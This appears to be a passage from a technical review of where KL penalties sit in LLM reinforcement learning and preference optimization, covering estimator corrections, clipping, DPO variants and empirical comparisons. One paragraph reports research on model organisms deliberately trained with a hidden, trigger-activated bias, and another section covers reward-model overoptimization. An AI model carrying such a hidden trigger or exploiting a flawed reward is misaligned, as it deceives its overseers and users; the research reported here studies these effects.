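Zhang and colleagues also derive versions whose multipliers in the last column are w(log w + 1) and −1. These have the same average gradients as the versions in the table but are noisier. When w = 1, the multipliers in the table are zero for every sample, whereas the alternative multipliers are nonzero and their contributions to the gradient cancel only on average.

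RPG has two implementations. One differentiates a loss that contains the ratio. The other puts the penalty in the advantage, recomputes it at each update, and treats the result as a constant by applying a stop-gradient. For reverse KL, this advantage is r − b − β log w, where b is the baseline. The second implementation therefore applies an up-to-date penalty on the reward side and also uses the ratio and clipping.

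They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems for 400 steps and compared RPG with GRPO and DAPO. DAPO is a GRPO variant that drops the KL penalty, raises the upper clipping limit and filters out prompts that are too easy or too hard. The best scores during training, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, were:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.0 | 40.6 |
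| DAPO | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| RPG, forward KL, differentiated loss | 61.8 | 48.7 |
| RPG, reverse KL, differentiated loss | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RPG, forward KL, penalty in advantage | 59.6 | 50.3 |
| RPG, reverse KL, penalty in advantage | 57.8 | 52.1 |

Most RPG versions beat DAPO, but the importance weight on the penalty probably isn't the reason. The runs used β = 0.0001 and a reference that moved with the policy. While w stays below the clipping limit of 1.28, β log w is less than 0.00003, tiny compared with the differences in reward. RPG also borrowed DAPO's clipping limits and prompt filtering, so its lead over GRPO comes from much more than the penalty. No run removed the weight while keeping everything else the same.

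The lead also varied with the benchmark. With a shorter response limit, REINFORCE++, another method without a value network, reached 62.0 on OlympiadBench, while the best RPG version reached 58.2. These experiments don't show how much it helps to use the weight that the derivation shows is correct.

### DeepSeek's corrected estimate

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) applies the same correction to a much larger model, multiplying k3 by each token's importance ratio and keeping the result in the loss. According to the paper, the original gradient gives huge weights to tokens that the policy now produces much less often than the reference does. The resulting noise accumulates over updates, lowers the quality of later samples and destabilizes training.

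Besides reweighting old samples, the correction turns k3's forward-KL gradient into the reverse-KL gradient. This happens even when w = 1, because the ratio is also differentiated. For a token 100 times rarer under the current policy than under the reference, the multiplier on the gradient of its log-probability shrinks from −99 to −4.6. If the token has also become half as likely since sampling, w halves the multiplier to −2.3. Much of the promised stability may therefore come from the change in KL direction, which would matter even with fresh samples. DeepSeek gives this reasoning for the change but no controlled comparison of the two estimators.

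DeepSeek takes π_old from the generation software's probabilities, so the ratio reflects both policy updates and numerical mismatch. A second safeguard masks the reward term for responses with negative advantages if the policy has moved too far from π_old on them. The KL term stays active for those responses because it is outside the mask. If the penalty were in the reward, the mask would remove it too.

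The report adds that the best penalty strength depends on the domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. β therefore still needs tuning even when the estimate is corrected.

### Tokens and whole responses

The corrected estimate, which DeepSeek calls unbiased, is unbiased only for the next-token KL in a given context. The contexts still come from the old policy, and the importance ratio for one token doesn't correct for the difference in how often the old and current policies reach its context.

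Suppose a hotel review begins with either an enthusiastic or a neutral word. After an enthusiastic word, the KL between the current policy's next-word distribution and the reference's is 2 nats, and after a neutral word it is zero. The first word is enthusiastic in 10 percent of the old policy's reviews and 50 percent of the current policy's. The second word therefore contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 nat to the current policy's KL.

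A token-level correction estimates the 2 nats correctly, but only 10 percent of the samples contain the enthusiastic context, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying by the first word's ratio as well, 0.5/0.1 = 5, gives the correct value of 1.

The exact correction weights the drift at each token by the product of the ratios for all tokens up to that one. This product quickly becomes very large or very small. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 percent more likely, the product is about 21,000, and if each has become 1 percent less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few responses would then dominate the batch, so trainers use token-level ratios and accept the bias.

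A corrected token-level loss still leaves out each token's effect on later drift. A reward-side penalty can include that effect through the return-to-go, but PPO multiplies the whole return by only the current token's ratio, so it doesn't correct for changes in how often earlier contexts or later tokens occur. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that none of its four placements gives an unbiased sequence-level gradient with old samples, not even k1 in the reward, which is unbiased on-policy.

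### Asynchronous experiments

The same paper tested how much these biases matter. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the MATH dataset and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both runs had an asynchrony level of 10, so responses could be about ten updates old. They used β = 0.005, 16 responses per prompt and up to 350 training steps.

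| Penalty | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|
| None | Unstable |
| k1 in reward | Stable |
| k3 in loss | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Unstable |
| k3 in reward | Unstable |

A penalty toward a fixed reference probably helps because it slows the policy's movement, so old samples stay closer to what the current policy would generate. The stable placements are also the two that still pull the policy toward the reference. k1 in the loss doesn't pull it there, and k3 in the reward can push it away even on-policy. Training was already unstable without a penalty, so the failures with k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward don't show that those placements made it worse.

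After training on MATH, the Qwen2.5 model with k1 in the reward outperformed the one with k3 in the loss on every evaluation task. The two runs differ in KL direction, credit for later tokens and importance weighting. A run with the corrected k3 would help show whether the missing importance ratio matters, although the correction also changes the KL direction.

### When clipping removes the penalty

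PPO's clipping can work against a reward-side penalty by removing its gradient. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 from the reward, a penalty of 0.3 and an importance ratio of 1.3. The total advantage is 0.7. Because this is positive and the ratio is above the clipping limit of 1.2, PPO removes the token's whole gradient, including the penalty's part. A separate loss-side penalty would still pull the token's probability toward the reference policy's.

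The ratio is also a crude measure of how far the policy has drifted from π_old. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces PPO's ratio limit with a limit on a divergence between π_old and π. The simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's probability. If a token goes from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100, although hardly any probability has moved. If another falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio stays within PPO's usual band. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO can therefore remove it for the first token and keep it for the second, even though the second token's probability changed far more.

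The replacement still cuts off the gradient at a boundary. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) refines the rule by predicting whether an update would increase the divergence, taking into account how the probabilities of all tokens change. Yao and colleagues instead put a smooth penalty in the loss, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by

1 − s|π − π_old|/δ

Here s is 1 if the update moves the token's probability further from its old value and −1 if it moves the probability back. Beyond a change of δ, the multiplier becomes negative and the update reverses.

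Yao and colleagues' method matched or beat the best alternative in all six training settings. Ordinary KL penalties toward π_old, including versions with k3, did worse. Applying the new penalty only beyond the usual boundary worked about as well as applying it everywhere, so they attribute most of the gain to the pull back toward π_old.

The reported settings make this explanation doubtful. The main runs used δ = 12.5, but a probability can't change by more than 1, so the formula would alter each gradient by at most 8 percent and never reverse it. Unless the reported value uses a different scale from the formula, the gain must come from something else, perhaps from keeping gradients that the other methods discard.

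A trainer who combines one of these limits with a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference policy still has to decide whether stopping an excessive update should also turn off the penalty.

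## Where does the penalty sit in direct preference optimization?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) includes the reference policy in its definition of the reward, which it computes from the policy's own probabilities, and adds no separate penalty to the reward or the loss. If the data covered every possible response, this would lead to the same optimum as a reverse-KL penalty. With a real dataset, DPO puts almost no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference on responses outside the data, and several variants try to restore that limit.

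### From the optimal policy to a classification loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy directly on people's comparisons of responses, without the separate reward model of RLHF. They start from the reverse-KL optimum, with its normalizing constant Z written out:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

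r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But it depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of human comparisons, a person prefers response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the rewards matters, and β log Z(x) cancels out of it. DPO replaces π* with the policy in training and minimizes

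−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

The DPO loss is a classification loss, which is small when the policy correctly predicts which response the rater chose. Rafailov and colleagues call β log(π/π_ref) the implicit reward. PPO subtracts the same quantity from the reward as a penalty.

In the hotel example, minimizing the DPO loss gives the same probabilities as reinforcement learning with a penalty did earlier. Suppose 73 percent of raters prefer the gushing summary, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of the gushing summary are e times the reference's, which gives a probability of 0.23. With β = 0.25, the probability is 0.86.

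In the DPO loss, β converts log-ratios into rewards rather than weighing the preference data against drift. With a smaller β, the policy has to move further from the reference model to represent the same preference.

Let Δ be the difference between the two log-ratios, and let p be the share of raters who prefer y_w. The average derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is

β(σ(βΔ) − p)

Training therefore increases Δ until the predicted preference matches p. Only the comparisons in which raters chose the other response lower Δ. If every rater prefers gushing, Δ keeps growing, and the probability of gushing approaches 1 for any β.

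*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that most DPO variants have the factor β in front of the derivative, so lowering β also shrinks the updates. At the start of training, when Δ = 0, the derivative for a single comparison is −β/2. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 to allow more drift also makes the first gradients ten times smaller.

DPO's derivation from the KL-penalized objective does not by itself limit how far the policy drifts from the reference, so any limit has to come from the data. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that any policy is the exact KL-regularized optimum for its own implicit reward. Even a hotel policy that gushes 99.9 percent of the time is optimal for a reward difference of 9.1β.

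### Responses outside the dataset

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate the problem with three responses. The reference gives a and b a probability of 0.45 each and c a probability of 0.1. The true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the rater preferred a to b. The DPO loss is then

log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β)

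The loss reaches its minimum when π(b) = 0, whatever π(a) is. The policy can then put half its probability on c, the worst response, without affecting the loss.

In RLHF, a policy like this would sample c half the time. The reward model might misjudge c, but each sample of c would still incur a penalty of β log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.6β. DPO never samples from the policy, so it has no such correction.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this in terms of coverage, a limit on how large the ratio π/π_ref can get. Under global coverage, one constant C bounds the ratio for every policy and every response. The paper proves that without global coverage, a policy can fit the preferences accurately on the reference's responses and still have an infinite reverse KL. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the penalized objective is at most proportional to C√ε, where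 ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference's responses.

If the reward model's scores never exceed R in absolute value, the RLHF optimum has a reverse KL of at most 2R/β from the reference, so RLHF needs the bound only for policies within that limit.

The KL can be infinite only if the reference gives some response zero probability, which a softmax never does. But C can still be enormous. GPT-2 has more than 10^112 possible 24-token continuations, so at least one has a probability below 10^−112. If the policy may choose any response, C is then above 10^112.

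The RLHF guarantee can be weak too. Song and colleagues note that a policy with a modest KL can have a ratio of about exp(KL/π(y)) for some response y. If the KL is 5 and the response has probability 0.1, the ratio is about e^50. Their result also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum for the learned reward.

### Adding an on-policy penalty to DPO

The remedy that Song and colleagues propose, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a loss-side penalty. At each step the trainer computes the DPO loss on recorded comparisons, samples new responses from the current policy, and adds

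λ · log π(y|x) · stop_gradient(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))

This term has the same gradient as k2 in the loss when k2 is computed over a whole response, so it follows the gradient of the exact reverse KL. The method needs no labels for the new responses, no reward model and no value network.

Song and colleagues derive the λ term from a constraint that keeps the reverse KL below 2R/β. A constraint has no effect on a policy that already satisfies it, but a penalty with a fixed λ still pulls that policy toward the reference. In the two-response hotel example, DPO alone reaches the intended optimum, so any positive λ would hold the policy closer to the reference than intended. HyPO therefore regularizes twice, with β inside the implicit reward and λ outside it.

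They tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models and three seeds. GPT-4 judged the win rates:

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The drop in KL is large at both sizes. The gain in win rate is clearer for the larger model, since the smaller one's results varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. Even so, PPO reached higher win rates in earlier work with a similar setup. On Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the average score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. HyPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, at 30.7 percent against 28.4 percent for DPO.

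Adding an explicit KL penalty to a different loss doesn't reproduce all of DPO's benefits. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies models that researchers deliberately give a hidden bias, which a trigger switches on. DPO preserved the models' knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning did, and the initial hypothesis was that DPO's implicit KL penalty was responsible. Adding a reverse-KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning changed the knowledge score by 0.015, 0.002 and −0.009 for the three biases, all within noise, while DPO's advantage was 0.09 to 0.12. This counts against the KL explanation, but the experiment didn't test adding a penalty to DPO itself.

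### IPO and unanimous raters

Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses the case where all raters agree. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO loses a source of regularization when it drops the separate reward model, and can end up with a deterministic policy. IPO replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one from a fixed policy:

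E[P(y ≻ y′)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

This probability can't exceed 1, so even unanimous preferences justify only a limited move away from the reference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the loss for one comparison as

(Δ − 1/(2τ))²

Unlike DPO's loss, this one rises again when Δ passes its target. If a share p of raters prefer y_w, the average loss is lowest at Δ = (2p − 1)/(2τ), while DPO's is lowest at log(p/(1 − p))/β. The two nearly agree for close calls when τ = β/4. In the hotel example with β = 1 and τ = 0.25, the resulting probabilities of gushing are:

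| Raters who prefer gushing | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 14% |
| 75% | 25% | 23% |
| 90% | 50% | 35% |
| 99% | 92% | 44% |
| 100% | 100% | 45% |

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the last row applies to DPO on each comparison taken alone. A model that shares parameters across many prompts can't fit every comparison perfectly, which limits the effect in practice.

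IPO does not constrain responses outside the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO's loss controls the ratio between the two responses but not how far each one is from the reference. In the three-response example, c is as unconstrained as before. Song and colleagues prove that IPO needs global coverage too.

### χPO changes the divergence

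Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep DPO's classification loss but build the implicit reward from a stricter divergence. With z = π/π_ref, many divergences have the form E[f(z)], averaged over the reference's responses. When the optimum gives every response some probability, it satisfies

r = β f′(z) + constant

and the constant cancels in a comparison, as β log Z did. Reverse KL has f(z) = z log z, which gives f′(z) = log z + 1 and so leads to DPO. (Forward KL has f(z) = −log z, and the same equation gives the optimum for k3 in the loss.) Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared term, (z − 1)²/2, to reverse KL. Then f′(z) = z + log z, and the implicit reward becomes

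β(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref))

The method, χPO, also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards. It keeps the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can make some probabilities exactly zero, where the equation no longer holds.

The extra term matters most when a rare response becomes common. Suppose the reference policy produces a response one time in 10,000, and the learned reward wrongly scores it 1 and everything else 0. With β = 0.1, the reverse-KL optimum assigns this response a probability of 69 percent, and the χPO optimum assigns it 0.09 percent. In general, for rewards between 0 and R, the ratio π/π_ref can reach about exp(R/β) under reverse KL but only about 1 + R/β under χPO. The same limit applies when a rare response really is better, so χPO is slow to adopt it.

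Huang and colleagues chose chi-squared because it measures how much an error in the reward can grow when the policy moves away from the data. They guarantee that, with n preference comparisons, χPO's expected reward falls short of that of any other policy π′ by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the average of π′/π_ref over the responses of π′. The guarantee for DPO depends instead on the policy that the data cover worst.

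The proportionality omits a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on C, which is unknown in practice. The proof also assumes that implicit rewards stay within a bounded range for every response, which a loss on recorded pairs alone can't ensure.

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries, with three seeds:

| β | Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
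|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

χPO is far more forgiving of a small β and of long training. But the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO, so part of the gap in the lower rows reflects how hard each method regularizes. At their best settings the two are within a point of each other, which is less than the standard errors. The results support χPO as a safer choice when β is hard to tune more than as a route to a better model.

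### Adding a supervised loss

Liu and colleagues add a supervised loss to DPO and call the result regularized preference optimization (RPO). They derive it by seeking the policy that scores best under a pessimistic reward function. This function has to fit the comparisons while making the policy's expected advantage over a baseline policy as small as possible, so the policy can't score well through high rewards that the data don't support.

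For any given reward function, the best policy is the reverse-KL optimum, and its penalized value is β log Z(x). What remains is to choose the reward function that minimizes

comparison loss + η E_base[β log Z(x) − r(x, y)]

where y comes from the baseline policy. By the formula for the reward, β log Z(x) − r(x, y) equals −β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The reference is fixed, so the pessimistic term turns into a supervised loss on the baseline's responses:

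DPO loss − ηβ E_base[log π(y|x)]

If the baseline is the reference policy, the added term is ηβ KL(π_ref‖π) plus a constant, so RPO has a forward-KL penalty in the loss. Differentiating this penalty directly gives the right gradient because the samples come from a fixed distribution. Liu and colleagues instead use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline. In the three-response example, this adds a multiple of −log π(a) to the loss, and only the policy that always answers a minimizes the total.

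They prove that RPO's shortfall against any policy that the data cover well shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof has to swap the order in which the policy and the reward function are chosen, which is valid if, for example, any weighted average of two allowed reward functions is also allowed. Huang and colleagues consider this kind of convexity unrealistic for language models. They construct a problem without this convexity in which DPO with a supervised loss fails, because the responses whose rewards are uncertain are too rare to appear in the data.

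In tests on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, RPO kept the probability of the preferred responses well above DPO's during training, but its gains in quality were smaller. GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO in 56 percent of comparisons for one model and 54 percent for the other, on 150 prompts each, so sampling error could account for either result. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 21.2 to 23.3 percent for the first model and from 15.4 to 15.5 percent for the second.

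### Squared errors for any reward

When the trainer has numerical rewards instead of comparisons, the reverse-KL optimum suggests another loss. At that optimum, r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response to a prompt. Writing c(y) for this quantity, a trainer can take any two responses and minimize

(c(y₁) − c(y₂))²/2

This puts the reward and the penalty inside one squared error. At the optimum, the error is zero for every pair of responses, whichever policy wrote them. Old samples therefore don't change the optimum, and the loss needs no importance ratio. In the hotel example with β = 1, the error is zero for a pair of different summaries only when the policy writes a gushing summary with probability 0.23. IPO is the special case in which the reward difference is always 1/2 and τ replaces β.

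With two fresh samples from the current policy, the average gradient of this loss is −2β times the gradient of the penalized objective. The average update therefore has the same direction as with k1 in the reward, and each response serves as the other's baseline. Off-policy, the source of the samples affects the path of training, but not the optimum, as long as the samples cover all the responses.

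*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) builds a method called AGRO on this optimality condition, which it calls generation consistency. AGRO outperformed a regularized policy gradient in several on-policy and off-policy settings, but according to the paper, very off-policy data can still make AGRO unstable.

Contrastive Policy Gradient likewise learns by comparing responses. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it because it accepts any numerical reward, treats a whole response as one action, and doesn't need PPO's critic. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also aims to learn from responses from any source without a separate value model. On programming contests, its method solved more problems than PPO within ten attempts, used less memory and produced more varied solutions.

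A squared error on pairs of a and b still does not constrain c. In practice, this differs from DPO because a reward function can score new responses. If the policy starts to produce c, the trainer can score it and include it in the next batch, which is not possible with a fixed set of human comparisons.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimizing against a learned reward model can eventually lower true quality. The same pattern appears in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They tried seven values of β for each method and had GPT-4 compare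 the results with the dataset's own summaries.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. With a small β, the best model often appeared a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and got worse almost immediately. IPO drifted less than the other methods at the same setting, and at 6.9 billion parameters its win rate showed little or no decline, which fits its finite target for Δ.

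Gao and colleagues' formula for RLHF also fitted the win rates well. With d as the square root of the reverse KL, it has the form

d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the data don't single out this formula.

The decline was hard to predict from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, both the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons and the loss had almost no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

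A falling probability for the preferred responses is also hard to interpret. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference's own responses, is −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Engineers usually train the reference on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its samples and their average log-probability has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In the experiments, the win rate improved early in this decline and worsened later.

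DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and the effect depends on where that probability goes. Song and colleagues show that it can correctly go to a better response missing from the data, if the model generalizes well from the features the responses share. Huang and colleagues give an example in which it goes to a worse one. Rafailov and colleagues tested a small network on a tree of possible sequences, with one comparison as the entire dataset. All three methods they tried made both sequences in the comparison less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside it.

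## What do comparisons on language models show?

Experiments on language models have mostly found k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward to be bad choices. Results for the two stable placements are mixed. One study found that k1 in the reward clearly outperforms k3 in the loss, while others found little difference between reverse-KL and forward-KL penalties. In several experiments on problems with checkable answers, the best scores came from training with no penalty.

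### All four placements on math problems

*A Comedy of Estimators* reports the most complete comparison. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Every sample came from the current policy, and the baseline for each response was the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. β ranged from 0.05 to 1.

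| Placement | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Reverse KL | Stable, best scores |
| k1 in loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable, lower scores |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training became unstable more easily than Qwen's. The paper's text gives 0.3 and 1 as the unstable values of β for Qwen, while a figure caption gives 0.1 and 1. The text is more likely to be right, because k1 adds more noise as β increases. When its training was stable, Qwen scored about the same as it did without a penalty, which is expected because the gradient of k1 in the loss averages zero.

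The instability at large β makes sense because k1 in the loss lowers every advantage by β. With rewards of 0 and 1 and this baseline, no advantage can exceed 1, so at β = 1 the optimizer never raises the probability of a sampled response, even a correct one. The effect of this shift on the gradient averages to zero over all possible responses, but a batch contains only a few of them. At β = 0.05, the shift is small compared with a typical advantage.

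The comparison between the two stable placements used models trained for 250 steps. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by these average relative margins:

| Model | Math tasks | Tasks outside math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so 19.06 percent would raise a score of 40 to about 47.6. For Qwen, the tasks outside math were the college physics, chemistry and biology tests in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. In the paper, Qwen gained more outside math, while Llama gained more on math. The three MMLU tests have about 350 questions in total. If a model starts with a score of 50 percent, a relative gain of 3.65 percent, like Llama's, is about six more correct answers.

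Raising β lowered the scores with both placements, so each did best at the smallest value tested. Part of the gap could therefore reflect how strongly each penalty constrained the model at the same β, rather than which gradient was correct. The paper also measured forward KL and entropy during training. Forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, and entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward, but the paper concludes that neither measurement explains the difference in scores. Because k3 in the loss penalizes forward KL, a lower value doesn't show that this policy was closer to the reference in every respect.

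In a smaller experiment with a different task, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to predict the output of a piece of code from its input, or the input from its output, without running the code. With β = 0.1, k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance. The run without a penalty did best, so here even the penalties with stable training led to worse results than no penalty.

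### The penalty in both places at once

The strongest evidence that the gradient matters comes from adding the same estimator to both the reward and the loss. The derivation showed that this supplies both parts of the derivative, so k1 and k3 should each match the reverse-KL gradient on average.

*A Comedy of Estimators* compared k1 and k3 penalties in the reward and in the loss on Qwen2.5-7B, with β = 0.1 and 150 training steps. k3 in the loss alone performed worse than k1 in the reward, k1 in both places and k3 in both places. k1 in the reward did best on math, and k3 in both places did best on the other tasks.

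Training collapsed with k3 in the reward alone, while k3 in the loss alone trained stably but scored lower. Using k3 in both places did better than either, because the loss term cancelled the faulty part of the reward term's gradient. This suggests that k3's large values were not enough to ruin training, since adding a second k3 term should not have helped if they were.

The experiment still doesn't separate the effect of the KL's direction from the effect of the credit given to earlier tokens. All three better combinations penalize sequence-level reverse KL, which includes each token's effect on later drift. Using k3 in the loss penalizes forward KL and leaves that effect out. A run with k2 in the loss, computed token by token, would help separate the two causes because it would penalize reverse KL but also leave out the effect on later drift.

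### Smaller differences in other studies

Tang and Munos found almost no difference between k3 in the loss and the correct gradient when they trained a Llama model on the same MATH problems. Their β was one-fiftieth of the smallest on-policy value in *A Comedy of Estimators*, and their policy probably stayed close to the reference.

Tang and Munos also plotted training reward against sequence-level KL, which shows how much reward each method achieved for a given amount of drift. With a larger β, the model reached the same reward with less drift. Putting k1 in the loss was the least efficient method at every β, since it doesn't restrain the policy. Comparing methods this way avoids assuming that the same β is equally strong in both. But the plot covers only training reward, and the large gains in *A Comedy of Estimators* were partly on tasks outside training.

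Liu and colleagues compared k1, k2 and k3 in the loss with no penalty, using Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained on about 7,300 math problems with on-policy GRPO, eight responses per problem, and rewards for both correct answers and correct formatting. They set β to 0.5, which is large for this kind of training. The average benchmark scores were:

| | 7B, math | 7B, general | 1.5B, math | 1.5B, general |
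|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

k1 in the loss behaved much like no penalty, as expected. In the smaller model, the training curves were nearly indistinguishable. In the larger one, the policy with k1 suddenly moved further from the reference late in training, although its accuracy stayed similar. The authors attribute this to the noise that k1 adds.

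k2 and k3 both cost the models much of what they would otherwise have gained. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference and had less variable rewards, and the authors count this as an advantage. But k3 scored slightly higher on average for both models and both groups of tasks. k2's gradient is that of reverse KL, so this ranking is the opposite of the one in *A Comedy of Estimators*, where the reverse-KL penalty won.

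The general scores also need careful interpretation. Before training, the 7B model scored 18.2 percent on ARC-Challenge and the 1.5B model scored 3.5 percent. Most questions on the test have four options, so guessing would give about 25 percent. The models must often have failed to give an answer in a form that could be scored. Without a penalty, the 7B model rose to 81.7 percent, and much of that gain probably came from learning how to answer rather than from new knowledge. A strong penalty toward a reference that answers badly prevents this improvement too. The comparison therefore shows the harm of staying near a poor reference more than it shows whether k2 or k3 is better.

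The study has no run with the penalty in the reward, so it doesn't test the equivalence that Liu and colleagues prove. The table also gives only one score per setting, with no estimate of how much scores vary between repeated runs. The gaps between k2 and k3 are at most two points, so they could be due to that variation.

### The same β can mean different penalties

These studies are hard to combine because the same β can have different effects, for reasons unrelated to the estimator's quality.

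One reason for the difference is the scale of the advantages. When half the answers are correct, GRPO's normalization doubles the task reward but not a loss-side penalty, so β = 0.5 in Liu and colleagues' runs is roughly like β = 0.25 without the division. According to the other study's text, Qwen's training with k1 in the loss became unstable close to that value. The two results for k1 are therefore more compatible than they appear from the coefficients alone.

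Evidence from larger models also shows that the scale of the advantage matters. Yao and colleagues limit divergence from the previous policy with a loss-side term multiplied by the absolute value of the advantage, so the reward and the penalty balance at the same amount of drift for every token. When they removed this factor in runs with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, performance fell and training became less stable. They tested a moving reference, but a penalty toward a fixed reference has the same problem if the advantages vary in size and β does not.

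Response length has a separate effect. Suppose a response has 500 tokens whose log-ratios add up to 5. With β = 0.05 and the penalty in the reward, the trainer subtracts 0.25 from the reward that it applies to every token. With k2 in the loss, a token with the average log-ratio of 0.01 has a penalty multiplier of 0.0005. The baseline removes the part of the reward-side penalty that all responses share, and much of the rest averages out, but a single update can still differ greatly between the two placements at the same β.

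A fair comparison would either tune β separately for each placement or compare policies that have drifted equally far from the reference. Tang and Munos did the second, but only for policies close to the reference. This matters less in the experiment with the penalty in both places, because the combinations with correct gradients share the same objective and differ mainly in noise. It still matters when any of them is compared with k3 in the loss at a single β.

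### A stronger penalty or more pretraining text

The choice between reward and loss also came up in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, although the two terms there did different jobs. To repair the drops on public language benchmarks, OpenAI tried raising the coefficient of the KL penalty in the reward. It also tried the pretraining term mentioned at the start, which rewards the model for predicting ordinary text:

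γ E_pretrain[log π(x)]

Here γ sets the weight of the new term and x is a passage from the pretraining data. Maximizing this term is the same as minimizing the forward KL from the distribution of pretraining text to the policy. Because the passages come from a fixed dataset, differentiating the term directly gives the right gradient.

The pretraining term worked better than a larger KL coefficient. At a suitable γ, it reversed the declines on SQuADv2 and DROP, two reading-comprehension benchmarks, with little reduction in the reward on validation prompts. Raising the KL coefficient greatly reduced that reward and never fully restored performance on either benchmark. Replacing the reference with the original GPT-3 gave similar results. With the pretraining term, the final model outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, but it still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2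 and translation.

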